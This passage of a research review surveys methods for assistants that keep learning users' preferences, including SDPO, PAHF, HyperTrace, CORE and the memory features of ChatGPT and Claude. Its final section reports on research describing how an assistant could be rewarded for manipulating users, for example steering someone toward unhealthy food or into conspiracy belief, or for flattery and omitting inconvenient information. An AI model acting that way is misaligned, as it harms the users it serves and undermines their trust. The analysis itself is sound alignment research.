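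Hypotheses add a smaller gain. The version with summaries beat plain self-distillation in all nine combinations of model and task, by 0.4 to 6.5 percentage points. Putting the hypotheses in the prompt without any training raised the accuracy of flight predictions from about 41% to 42–48%, far below the results with training.

The way the system revises its text also affects accuracy. A simpler version kept one running summary and rewrote it after each part of the history. With one model, this lowered accuracy on flights from 61.8% to 50.5%, which was worse than training on the raw history. Hwang and colleagues explain that errors in a running summary can carry over into later versions, and that recent evidence can overwrite older information that is still correct. So moving preferences from the weights into text doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Unlike the film experiment with WASP, Hwang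 and colleagues' main comparisons also don't measure revised and unchanged preferences separately.

### What a service would have to store

The methods differ widely in what they keep for each user and how they update it:

| Method | What it learns from | Stored for each user | Work for each update | Evidence on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | The user's next message | A full copy of the model, if trained as in the tests | Training the model | Kept three compatible preferences over 1,500 interactions |
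| SPRInG | Texts the user wrote | 6.2 MB adapter and 0.3 MB of texts | Training the adapter on 30% of new texts | Steady scores on new texts over four periods |
| WASP | Texts or ratings from the user | 8.7 MB state | One pass through the hypernetwork | Kept 99.7% of film preferences that an update left out |
| COPE | Occasional comments and scores, plus predicted scores | Embedding of about 40 KB | Training the shared model and the embedding | Did well on topics it returned to after up to 16 other requests |
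| HypReflect | Messages, personal details or choices | Written hypotheses, plus separate weights if trained per user | Revising the hypotheses and training the model | No separate score for old preferences in the main comparisons |

The numbers aren't directly comparable because the methods used different base models and tasks, and the last column covers very different tests. Only WASP's film experiment checks whether a single update changes what it should and keeps the rest.

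The published settings for SDPO mention no adapter, so each user might need a full copy of the model. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so copies for 100 million users would take 1.6 billion GB, which is impractical. For the same number of users, SPRInG's adapters and stored texts would take about 650,000 GB, which is large but feasible for a major company, and COPE's embeddings would take about 4,000 GB. Adapters would be larger for the much bigger models that most commercial services use.

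Computation could be a greater obstacle than storage. If each user needed one update a day and each update took ten seconds on one graphics processor, 100 million users would keep about 11,600 processors busy around the clock. WASP's approach reduces this work by avoiding separate training for each user, and a threshold for updates reduces it further. Personal weights also make answers harder to serve, because a server can normally process many people's requests together when they all use the same weights. Adapters keep most of this advantage because users still share the main model, but a full copy of the model for each user would lose it.

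COPE uses a shared model that learns from everyone instead of separate weights, so training on one group's feedback could change answers for another group. The tests with 256 users don't show how serious this problem would be with millions. Cao and colleagues suggest updating the model for one group of users at a time and relying on retrieval from past conversations for the others.

Adapters also don't carry over when a company replaces the main model, so it has to retrain every user's adapter or start again without what the old ones had learned. WASP would need a new hypernetwork, which would have to rebuild each user's state. For either retraining or rebuilding, the company would have to keep people's past interactions, even if the personalised model no longer needs them for everyday use.

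## Can a written memory of the user replace further training?

A written record of the user removes the need to rebuild adapters for each new model, because the new model can read the old one's notes. The model's weights stay fixed. The system looks up relevant notes before it answers, puts them in the prompt, and rewrites them when it learns something new. Editing the notes is easy, but the system still has to decide which ones to edit and when. In June, for example, it would have to replace the note about Ruth's short answers and leave the one about tables alone.

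### Asking first and correcting afterwards

Liang and colleagues built Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF) around a record of this kind. For each request, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It searches its notes for anything relevant. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user a question and saves the answer.
2. It acts, using the request, the notes it found and any answer it received.
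3. If the user says the action was wrong, it revises its notes.

A language model checks whether the feedback contains a personal preference ("thank you" doesn't) and, if so, condenses it into a short note. The system then finds the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them into one note that replaces the old one. Otherwise, the system saves the new note separately.

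The merge depends on how the model interprets the feedback. If Ruth says an answer was too short to read to her father, the model could write "prefers long answers" or "prefers long answers when reading aloud". Only the second note would still be right at lunchtime, when she reads alone.

The agent can fill gaps in its notes by asking the user questions, but it has no reason to ask about an outdated note that looks correct. A correction from the user can fix that note, but only after the agent has made a mistake.

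Liang and colleagues prove upper limits on the errors caused by preference changes and by ambiguous requests. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, 300 of them ambiguous, and her preferences change 10 times. If each correction fixes the notes at once, the changes cause at most 10 mistakes. A well-chosen question with four possible answers cuts the chance of error on an ambiguous request to at most a quarter. Asking one question per ambiguous request therefore leaves at most 75 expected mistakes, and asking two leaves at most about 19. The proof also assumes that every answer is truthful.

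In the tests, the agent used GPT-4o and performed two sets of tasks for simulated users. In the household tasks, 40 users asked a robot to fetch or put away objects, often hinting at their situation, such as being drowsy. In the shopping tasks, 20 users asked for a product, and the agent chose one of three products or none. Each product had three relevant features, and a single unacceptable feature made it the wrong choice.

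Both sets had four phases. The agent learned the users' preferences with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the agent went through another round of learning and another test. These are the shares of test tasks it got right:

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
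| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's main text places the 67.9% and 70.5% after the change, but its results table lists them before it.)

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory at all. It had stopped asking because its outdated notes seemed to cover everything. The agent recovered when it received corrections. Letting it ask questions as well made no clear difference to its household score after the change, though it did help with shopping. Asking questions helped mainly earlier, when the agent was still learning and could avoid mistakes by asking.

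The shopping scores are harder to interpret because every agent with a memory did much better after the change than before it, including the one that received no corrections. The second test may have been easier for agents with notes, or the extra round of learning may have helped, so the rise doesn't measure adaptation alone.

Liang and colleagues also made sweeping changes, reversing the logic behind each household user's preferences and reshuffling the shoppers' preferences for every feature. An agent that deleted all its notes at the first sign of an error could do well on this test, but it would lose Ruth's preference about tables. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. A careless correction can therefore overwrite an accurate note.

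### Keeping several explanations

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, reduce this risk by keeping five competing hypotheses about what the user wants in the current conversation, each with a weight. When she chooses between answers, a language model scores every option as if each hypothesis in turn were true. The Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options where needed, turns those scores into the probability of her actual choice. The system then updates the weights:

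$$w_{\text{new}} \propto w_{\text{old}} \times P(\text{her choice} \mid \text{hypothesis})$$

Suppose that in March the memory holds two hypotheses about Ruth: "wants short answers", with a weight of 0.6, and "wants answers without tables", with a weight of 0.4. She then picks a long answer without a table over a short one with a table. If that choice had a probability of 20% under the first hypothesis and 90% under the second, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to new weights of 0.25 and 0.75. A memory with only the note "short answers" would have contained no alternative to switch to.

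When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system drops weak ones, merges near-duplicates and fills the free places with hypotheses about aspects of the user's preferences that it hasn't considered. It also skips messages that reveal little about preferences, such as greetings. These messages made up 49% of the turns in one dataset.

At the end of a conversation, the system moves the weights in its long-term memory towards the new ones. The size of the move, α, depends on how many useful choices there were, n, and how evenly the weights are spread, H, which runs from 0 (all on one hypothesis) to 1 (all equal):

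$$\alpha = (1-e^{-n})\sqrt{1-H}$$

If the five hypotheses end up equally likely, α is zero and the memory keeps its old weights. If three choices make one hypothesis almost certain, α is about 0.95 and the new weights almost replace the old ones. The memory can therefore adapt quickly when the user's preferences really change, but three clear choices made in a passing mood could have the same effect. The system limits the damage by labelling each hypothesis with a topic and retrieving those that suit the current conversation.

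Shen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 on 50 real people from PRISM and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. After 20 turns, it predicted 61.4% of choices on PRISM and 37.7% on PersonaMem-v2, compared with 54.4% and 30.4% for the best alternative, a running summary of up to ten bullet points. The summary's accuracy dropped sharply when people began a new conversation, while the method's weighted hypotheses lost less. Some later turns included as few as ten users, so the exact margins are uncertain.

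Predicting a choice is easier than writing a suitable answer. The researchers also measured whether the model's own answer was more similar to the answer the user chose than to any she rejected. On PersonaMem-v2, every method's answers were on average more similar to a rejected answer than to the chosen one. HyperTrace came first when a language model judged the similarity, but the bullet-point summary did better than HyperTrace on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

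Removing any one of four parts of the method, such as the topic labels or the filter for uninformative messages, lowered its accuracy on PRISM to between 50% and 56%, roughly the level of the bullet-point summary. Withholding 80% of the choices did less harm, lowering accuracy from 58.8% to 55.7% in a test with a cheaper mix of models.

The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs a lot of computation. Each turn cost about 2.8 cents with GPT-5 and 1.3 cents with the cheaper mix. At those prices, one turn a day for 100 million users would cost $1.3 million to $2.8 million a day. The method also learns only from choices between answers, so it can't use a comment such as "that was too long", which PAHF would save directly.

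### When new evidence should leave the record alone

In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study what they call persona drift, in which the system's picture of the user moves away from what she wants, often because the system gave too much weight to a passing remark. This differs from preference drift, in which the user herself changes.

Their method, CORE, divides the stored picture into slots, such as one for answer length, and gives each possible value a probability. For each new message and slot, it measures whether the message is relevant, whether its meaning is clear, and whether it conflicts with the current belief. It then makes one of three decisions:

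- **Commit** revises the stored belief.
- **Defer** leaves the belief as it is because the evidence is relevant but unresolved. The system may ask about it.
- **Ignore** keeps irrelevant or clearly temporary evidence out of the record.

If the system commits, a gate g between 0 and 1 controls the size of the revision:

$$b_{\text{new}}(v) \propto b_{\text{old}}(v)\,e^{\,g\,\Delta(v)}$$

Here $b(v)$ is the probability of value $v$, and $\Delta(v)$ is how strongly the message supports it. Suppose the system is 90% sure that Ruth wants short answers and 10% sure that she wants long ones, and a message supports "long" 3 points more than "short". The probability of "short" falls to 67% if $g$ is 0.5 and to 31% if $g$ is 1. If the system defers or ignores the message, $g$ is zero and the probability stays at 90%.

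Without this control, weak evidence can add up to a wrong conclusion. Counted at full strength, five passing remarks that each favour "long" by half a point would lower the probability of "short" from 90% to 42%, even if Ruth's preference had never changed.

To test CORE, Zhang and colleagues wrote dialogues that first establish a user's preferences, then add ambiguous or temporary hints, and finally apply social pressure, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the established preferences under this pressure, compared with 71.9 for the best alternative. It wrongly saved conflicting evidence to memory in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 20.9% when the pressure came before any preference had been established, because the system had nothing reliable to compare the new evidence with.

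Most of this test rewards a system for keeping its existing beliefs. In separate tests of real changes, CORE could revise its belief immediately after an explicit, lasting change, but waited for confirmation of a tentative one. The researchers acknowledge that this caution may delay adaptation when people express a change weakly, as Ruth does in June.

CORE also doesn't save deferred evidence for later. It reconsiders that evidence only if it is still in the dialogue when something related comes up. If Ruth drops one hint in each of five separate chats, CORE could defer all five and never combine them. HyperTrace is better suited to gathering scattered evidence because it carries its weights from one conversation to the next, though Ruth would have to choose between answers.

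CORE is not a purely written memory either, because its record consists of probabilities and it uses a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained to make the three decisions. That training teaches the model how to maintain a record, so the weights don't have to change for each user. The slots limit what CORE can track precisely, and between 9% and 13% of the attributes in the three test sets didn't fit any predefined value.

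### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

Commercial assistants already keep written records, and their makers have had to deal with outdated entries. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes three main kinds of record:

| Record in ChatGPT | Who writes it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user | The user edits them |
| Saved memories | ChatGPT, on request or by itself | They stay until the user edits or deletes them |
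| Summary drawn from past chats and other sources | ChatGPT | ChatGPT keeps updating it, and the user can correct it |

OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024. According to its *Dreaming*, they depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, and tended to become outdated. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that they could also contradict one another. OpenAI addressed these problems with a background process that reads many conversations and rewrites the memory. The company introduced the first version in 2025 as a supplement to saved memories and began rolling out a more capable version in June 2026.

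In OpenAI's example, the new system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. A date makes this kind of update fairly easy, but the system couldn't use a date to tell that Ruth no longer preferred short answers.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives results from OpenAI's internal tests of its 2025 and 2026 systems. The score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, so the new system still failed more than a quarter of that test. The score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The scores don't separate preferences that changed from ones that stayed the same.

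Users can read the summary, correct it, or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. They can also look at the sources below an answer, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May. But OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and that the sources may not include everything that shaped an answer. Ruth could therefore find nothing wrong in her summary and still get answers based on an old chat.

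Fully removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory also takes several steps, because the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats, any files and any connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a saved memory made from it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves its source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If the user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

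Anthropic keeps Claude's memory in a list of short files organised by topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now adds to these files during a chat, whereas it used to summarise conversations afterwards. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can use the new date. Users can read, edit or delete each file, and pause or reset the whole memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless the user switches this on.

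Claude can also search past conversations on request. It keeps a separate memory for each project, which helps with preferences that depend on the situation. If Ruth kept a project for the evening readings, a note there about long answers wouldn't affect her lunchtime questions, but she would have to set up the project herself. Instructions in a Profile section apply everywhere, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*.

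### Text or weights

A user can read a note, see that it is wrong and fix it before her next question. She can't do this with an adapter, because a single preference may be spread over millions of weights. A service can delete her whole adapter, but has no simple way to remove one preference and keep the rest.

A written memory makes selective deletion easier but doesn't guarantee it. In one failure that Shen and colleagues describe, the assistant was not supposed to remember that a simulated user read African literary classics. HyperTrace recorded that it shouldn't assume this interest, but it kept new hypotheses from the same message about her taste for postcolonial literature. Deleting the original note would have left those hypotheses in place.

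Notes are also small. A profile of 2,000 characters takes about 2 KB, so profiles for 100 million users would fit in 200 GB, compared with roughly 650,000 GB for SPRInG's adapters and stored texts. But the model has to read the relevant notes at every request, and they become harder to find as the record grows. Summaries keep the record short but can lose information. Hwang and colleagues found that errors in a running summary carried over into later versions, and a background process that keeps rewriting a user's memory could have the same problem.

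Even a correct note doesn't ensure a suitable answer. On HorizonBench, GPT-6 Astra chose the right reply only 49% of the time when the relevant conversations included an explicit statement of the user's current preference. Better retrieval or a tidier memory can't fix errors the model makes after reading the right information.

Training can avoid this step by changing how the model writes by default. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a model trained with self-distillation (SDPO) matched and sometimes beat the original model, even though the original had the user's full profile in its prompt. The researchers suggest that learning from interaction can pick up signals that are hard to put into a prompt. The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the profile was complete and correct, whereas a real memory system would have to infer it.

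But the model only summarised Reddit posts in a simulated user's preferred style, and a larger model both played the user and judged the results. Training may therefore have conveyed the larger model's particular standard for "casual" better than the word itself could. A stronger model might also follow a written profile more closely. The result doesn't cover facts about the user, preferences that depend on the situation, or several preferences that change at different times.

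Other comparisons also favour training, but not all of them show that each user needs separate training. Putting Hwang and colleagues' hypotheses in the prompt of an untrained model helped far less than training did. But in Cao and colleagues' tests with feedback on a quarter of the answers, training a model that used written profiles closed nearly 90% of its gap with COPE, even though the information about each user was still in text.

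A service could therefore train one model to use and update notes well, then keep what it learns about each user in a record that the user can edit. This would suit Ruth's preference about tables, which is easy to state once somebody has noticed it. It would work less well for preferences that are hard to describe briefly, such as a taste in films. For those, the service could keep examples of the user's past choices alongside the notes, or train an adapter, though the user couldn't read it.

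## Have continual methods been tested on preferences that were not predefined?

Continual methods have been only partly tested on preferences that were not predefined. Most of the evidence for storing preferences in notes or in model weights comes from invented users with predefined preferences. A few tests used records of real people, whose preferences nobody had listed. None of the tests below had a person use a system for weeks while it learned from them.

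### Who the users were

| Method or benchmark | Users | Source of the preferences | Timing of changes | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Simulated | Researchers' list of writing styles | Set by researchers | The model that played the user |
| SPRInG | Dated texts by 200 people | No list | Unscheduled, except in one added test | Word overlap with the person's own text |
| WASP, writing | Dated texts by 400 people | No list | Unscheduled | Word overlap with the person's own text |
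| WASP, films | Simulated, with real film titles | Likes and dislikes for four genres | Set by researchers | Match with the assigned tastes |
| COPE | 256 simulated | Written profiles | Set by researchers | Simulated user's score, plus one person on 204 pairs |
| HypReflect | Simulated | Writing styles, profiles and flight features | No change in the main comparisons | Language model, or match with simulated choices |
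| PAHF | 60 simulated | Written profiles | Set by researchers | Match with the profile |
| HyperTrace | Recorded choices of 50 people, plus 50 simulated users | No list for the people, profiles for the rest | Unscheduled | Match with the choices, and a language model for written answers |
| PEARL | Recorded ratings by people | No list | Researchers inverted the ratings | The ratings, inverted where needed |
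| NS-DPO | National survey answers and reward models | Existing questions and reward models | Set by researchers | Match with the labels |
| HorizonBench | 360 simulated | Finite set of values | Set by the generator | Answer key |

SDPO's method is open-ended because its model never sees the researchers' list of preferences. It could in principle learn from a complaint about tables as easily as from one about emojis. But in the test, the simulated user complains only about what is on the list. Even when it switches from concise and casual to detailed and professional, the researchers had already described both styles. Li and colleagues also define HorizonBench's preferences in advance, so a life event only replaces one value with another from a finite set.

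Listed preferences are also easier to learn because they have names. A model has already learned roughly what "casual" means, and a simulated user can ask for it in one sentence.

The main test of COPE includes no new types of preference, because Cao and colleagues arranged the 51 training requests so that every type came up before the final test. The test therefore shows whether a system can apply a familiar type of preference to a new task, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar one.

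With HypReflect, Hwang and colleagues trained models on choices between flights described by four features, then tested them on flights with two to eight features and on hotels. Accuracy was 62% to 76% on the original task, 56% to 66% with different numbers of features, and 56% to 64% on hotels. Some of what the models learned carried over, but researchers had still chosen every feature.

A newer benchmark has the same limit. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests an assistant over 99 sessions with four simulated users. The researchers control how the users' preferences for interacting with the assistant change. The users have detailed lives and react to what the assistant does, so an early mistake can affect later sessions. This is more realistic than a fixed transcript, but four users can't represent much of the variety among people.

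### What real histories can show

SPRInG and WASP are the main exceptions, because their writing tests follow real people over time and nobody planned the changes. Such data are hard to find. The collection that SPRInG draws on has four writing tasks, but one has no dates and another has restricted access. SPRInG had to recover the dates of the product reviews by matching each review to the original Amazon data.

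These histories can show whether a model gets better at predicting what someone will write next, but not whether she would have liked the model's output. Her writing is also a doubtful guide to what she wants to read, since someone who writes long reviews may want short answers.

Another problem is that the scoring measures wording rather than approval. Suppose a customer wrote "The battery lasts all day". A model that writes "The battery lasts an hour" matches three of her five words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.6, although the meaning is the opposite. "It runs from morning to night" has the right meaning but scores zero. Averaging over many texts reduces the effect of such cases, but it does not turn the score into a measure of approval.

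HyperTrace's test on PRISM is closer to what a personalised assistant must do, because the participants chose between answers and the method had to predict their choices. Shen and colleagues also compared HyperTrace's description of each person with that person's survey answers. A language model rated the match at 4.19 out of 5 for HyperTrace and 3.91 for the running summary.

PRISM provides less evidence about how preferences change. Shen and colleagues sampled their 50 people from the 621 of 1,396 participants who had more than 20 turns. Most of the 50 began a new conversation between turns 18 and 22, so the test measures how well a method handles a new topic. For the 20 people with the most conversations, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.2% within their second conversation, but nobody recorded whether any of them had changed their minds.

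The tests of PEARL and NS-DPO also used real people's answers, but no individual changed their mind. The PEARL test simulated change by inverting people's ratings, and the NS-DPO test did so by switching from one country's survey answers to another's.

The survey behind HorizonBench may be the best record of real people changing unlisted preferences. Participants supplied some of the preferences themselves, rated them before and after a planned event, and wrote explanations of what had changed. The data include no interactions with an assistant, so nobody knows what these people would have said to one or which answers they would have preferred.

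Li and colleagues used simulated users in the benchmark itself because a real chat log doesn't show which preferences the user actually had, and several different sequences of preferences could have produced the same conversation. For real people, the nearest substitute for known preferences is to keep asking them what they prefer, as the survey did.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

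Some studies have simulated particular people and compared the simulations with the people themselves. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of about 1,000 participants, then had it answer a social survey as that person. The model matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

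Other results are much weaker. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) compared people with their simulated versions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. Their answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2, although the simulations used extensive earlier data about each person. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. The personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to predict anyone's exact answer.

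These studies mostly asked for answers to set questions. A personalisation test also depends on how users talk, and there an assistant model may be a poor stand-in. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, also from 2025, Naous and colleagues trained a model to write the user's side of conversations. With an ordinary assistant model playing the user, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and coding tasks. With their trained user model, it solved 57.4%. They also found that better assistants made worse simulated users. (This doesn't establish that real people would have got 57.4%.)

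*Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 paper by Seshadri and colleagues, compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who worked with an assistant on customer-service tasks for a shop. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user, a larger difference than many of the gaps between personalisation methods in the previous sections. Compared with real participants, simulated users made the assistant look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

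None of these four studies tested whether a simulated person changes their mind when the real person does. They also based their simulations on real people, whereas most personalisation benchmarks use profiles that don't describe a specific person.

Simulated users also give more frequent and more specific feedback than real users do. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, the simulated user comments on one or two relevant preferences after every answer. In PAHF's shopping tasks, a wrong choice brings a correction that names the exact feature at fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports general training on WildFeedback, a selection of real chats that contain signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for a revision. WildFeedback contains only about 3% of the original collection.

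In the same paper, Qwen3-8B's score on hard maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0% to 15.5% after training on the selected chats, but fell to 13.4% after training on the same number of randomly chosen ones. The random chats also led to smaller gains in following instructions. These experiments pooled many users, so they don't measure personalisation, but they suggest that a method tuned on talkative simulated users will learn more slowly from real ones.

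### When one model plays the user and judges the result

Suppose a language model simulates a user who likes casual answers, and its feedback trains the assistant towards what the model classes as casual. If the same model then judges the assistant, it applies the same standard. A high score shows that the assistant has learned that standard, which may not match what a person would call casual.

The size of the error depends on how often people agree with the judge. Suppose the trained assistant wins 95% of comparisons according to the model. If a person agrees with the model's verdict on 80% of pairs, whichever answer it chose, she will prefer the trained assistant in

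$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 77\%$$

of comparisons. If she agrees on only 60%, the figure drops to 59%. Training could lower it further, because it favours answers that please this particular model, including ones that please it for the wrong reasons.

This problem is clearest in SDPO's personalisation tests, where one model both writes the user's messages and judges the answers. Other researchers took precautions. Shen and colleagues used models from different companies to run HyperTrace and to evaluate it, then repeated the evaluation with another judge and got much the same ranking. Cao and colleagues changed the model that simulated COPE's users, and their human annotator judged answers without seeing the simulator's scoring criteria.

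Using a different model as the judge can reveal quirks specific to one model, but different models may make the same mistakes about what people like. The human annotator is a more independent check, although this was one person judging on behalf of invented users.

Fixed rules remove the circularity because no model judges the result. In PAHF's shopping tasks, Liang and colleagues check the chosen product against a table of features that the user accepts. This works only because the table lists everything the user cares about. The same rules can't be used to check whether a product meets an unlisted preference, because only the person who has that preference can judge that.

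### What a fair test would measure

A single accuracy score hides the difference between a system that adapts well and one that changes its mind too easily. Four measures would separate them:

1. **Adoption** is the number of interactions between a real change and the point where the system reliably follows the new preference.
2. **Retention** is the accuracy on unchanged preferences after an update, compared with the accuracy before it.
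3. **False updates** are the times when a system abandons a correct preference although nothing has changed.
4. **Unlisted success** is the accuracy on preferences that no designer wrote down, reported separately.

Liang and colleagues use two measures worth adopting. The first is the average error over all attempts so far, which penalises a system for mistakes it makes while learning. The second is the share of tasks on which the user had to give feedback. The second matters because a system could adapt quickly by asking so many questions that nobody would want to use it.

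Testing retention requires a user who changes one preference and keeps another, as in WASP's film test. To test for false updates, a study needs users whose preferences stay the same but who make ordinary slips and have passing moods. The closest published measure of false updates is how often CORE wrongly saved conflicting evidence, but that test used written dialogues.

To measure how well a system learns preferences that nobody listed in advance, researchers could ask participants to explain some of their choices in their own words. People who haven't seen the systems' predictions could then sort these reasons by whether they appear on a prepared list. None of the tests in the table reports a separate score for unlisted preferences. The score has to be separate because rare preferences barely affect an average.

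An invented example shows why adoption and false updates belong together. Two systems track whether a user wants short or long answers. She slips on 10% of her choices. The quick system switches whenever one choice contradicts its estimate, while the patient system waits for three contradictory choices in a row. If each choice contradicts the estimate with probability p, the average wait for k contradictions in a row is

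$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}$$

After a real change, p is 0.9, because she follows her new preference unless she slips. If nothing has changed, her choices contradict a correct estimate only when she slips, so p is 0.1.

| | Quick system | Patient system |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed after a real change | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| False updates per 100 comparisons without a change | 9 | 0.09 |
| Requests with the wrong estimate per 100, without a change | 10 | 0.3 |

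The quick system adopts new preferences sooner but makes far more false updates. It would do better overall only if the user changed her mind at least about once every 30 comparisons. A benchmark in which every user changes and nobody slips would still rank it first, because it would adopt each change after one comparison, while the patient system would need three.

### What a long study would cost

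Cao and colleagues say they used simulated users because of privacy and because there are few long-term records of real people's conversations with an assistant. Those conversations can cover health, money and family, which makes them hard to share. A long study also risks being out of date by the time it ends, because a new model may have replaced the one tested.

Real changes are also infrequent, so a study needs many people. In Li and colleagues' survey, 160 people had about 82 events over 13 weeks that were followed by large changes in several ratings, and some of those changes were probably noise. Suppose researchers gave two groups different systems and compared the share of such changes each system adopted within ten interactions. They would need about 390 changes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference around a rate of 50%.

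At the survey's rate, the study would need about 1,500 people for 13 weeks. If each person used the assistant for ten minutes every weekday, the study would take about 16,000 hours of participants' time. Paying them $15 an hour would cost about $240,000, before allowing for dropouts. If only one change in five affected what people wanted from an assistant, the study would need about 7,500 people, or the same 1,500 for more than a year.

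A smaller study could still measure false updates and retention, because every participant has preferences that stay the same. Even 100 people who each made five comparisons a week for 13 weeks would provide 6,500 choices. Researchers could repeat some pairs to measure how often each person contradicts herself. They could also run many methods on the same recorded choices, as Shen and colleagues did with PRISM, instead of recruiting a new group for each one. But recorded choices can't show how a participant would have answered a question nobody asked her, so methods like PAHF would still need live users.

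## What should a system that keeps learning from a user refuse to learn?

A system could adopt new preferences quickly, keep the old ones, and still serve its user badly. It may have caused the change in preferences that it is adapting to, or the user may be rewarding it for something it shouldn't do. Ruth's settings menu largely avoids both problems because its developers could check every option before release, and her choices couldn't teach the system anything else. A system that keeps learning from her could learn behaviour that its developers never checked.

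### When a system can gain by changing the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant could obey either request. But if its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. She would then be truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

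Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, to make a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the next state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current ones and the system's action $a_t$. The reward $R_\theta$ is the rating that a person in state θ gives that step. The state θ is similar to the preference state $u_t$ but also includes beliefs and emotions. Because the action affects the next θ, the system can change the person who rates it. A person can also rate the same step differently in different states of mind, and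 the formula doesn't determine which rating should count.

In their worked example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. If the assistant stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0. These are the totals over five steps:

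| Whose ratings count | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +500 | 0 |

If the ratings from each step are added up, the total after T steps is 100(T − 2), so influencing Bob gives a positive total from the third step onwards. Recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time are scored this way, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

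Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is closer to the last row, since people compare answers after reading them. This rewards whatever makes an answer look good in hindsight, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information. Self-distillation (SDPO) has a similar weakness. It learns from the message a user sends after reading an answer, and the answer may have influenced that message.

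### Eight objectives and what goes wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose ratings count:

| Objective | Ratings that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can block later changes of mind |
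| Natural shifts | Those she would have given if the system had done nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each step, provided her preferences develop as they would have anyway | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The user's now, for the next step only | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | Those of one "correct" version of her, such as what she would want after careful reflection | Somebody has to choose that version |
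| ParetoUD | All possible versions of her, none of which may be worse off than if the system had done nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The initial objective can lock Bob into a belief, even though the system gains nothing by changing the ratings it uses. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, persuading him again if he starts to have doubts. Continually retraining on his latest preferences may not free him, because as a believer he may ask to stay one.

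Optimising the initial objective can also lead someone to lose the preferences it is meant to respect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will dislike it if he becomes one. A system that follows his original ambition encourages him to write poetry and keeps him writing even after he comes to rate every step at −10.

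Using the preferences a user would endorse after reflection has the same weakness. Even if everyone agreed on what Derek would want after reflection, fulfilling that wish could turn him into someone who no longer wants it. Nobody knows what most people would endorse, so whoever designs the system ends up choosing for them.

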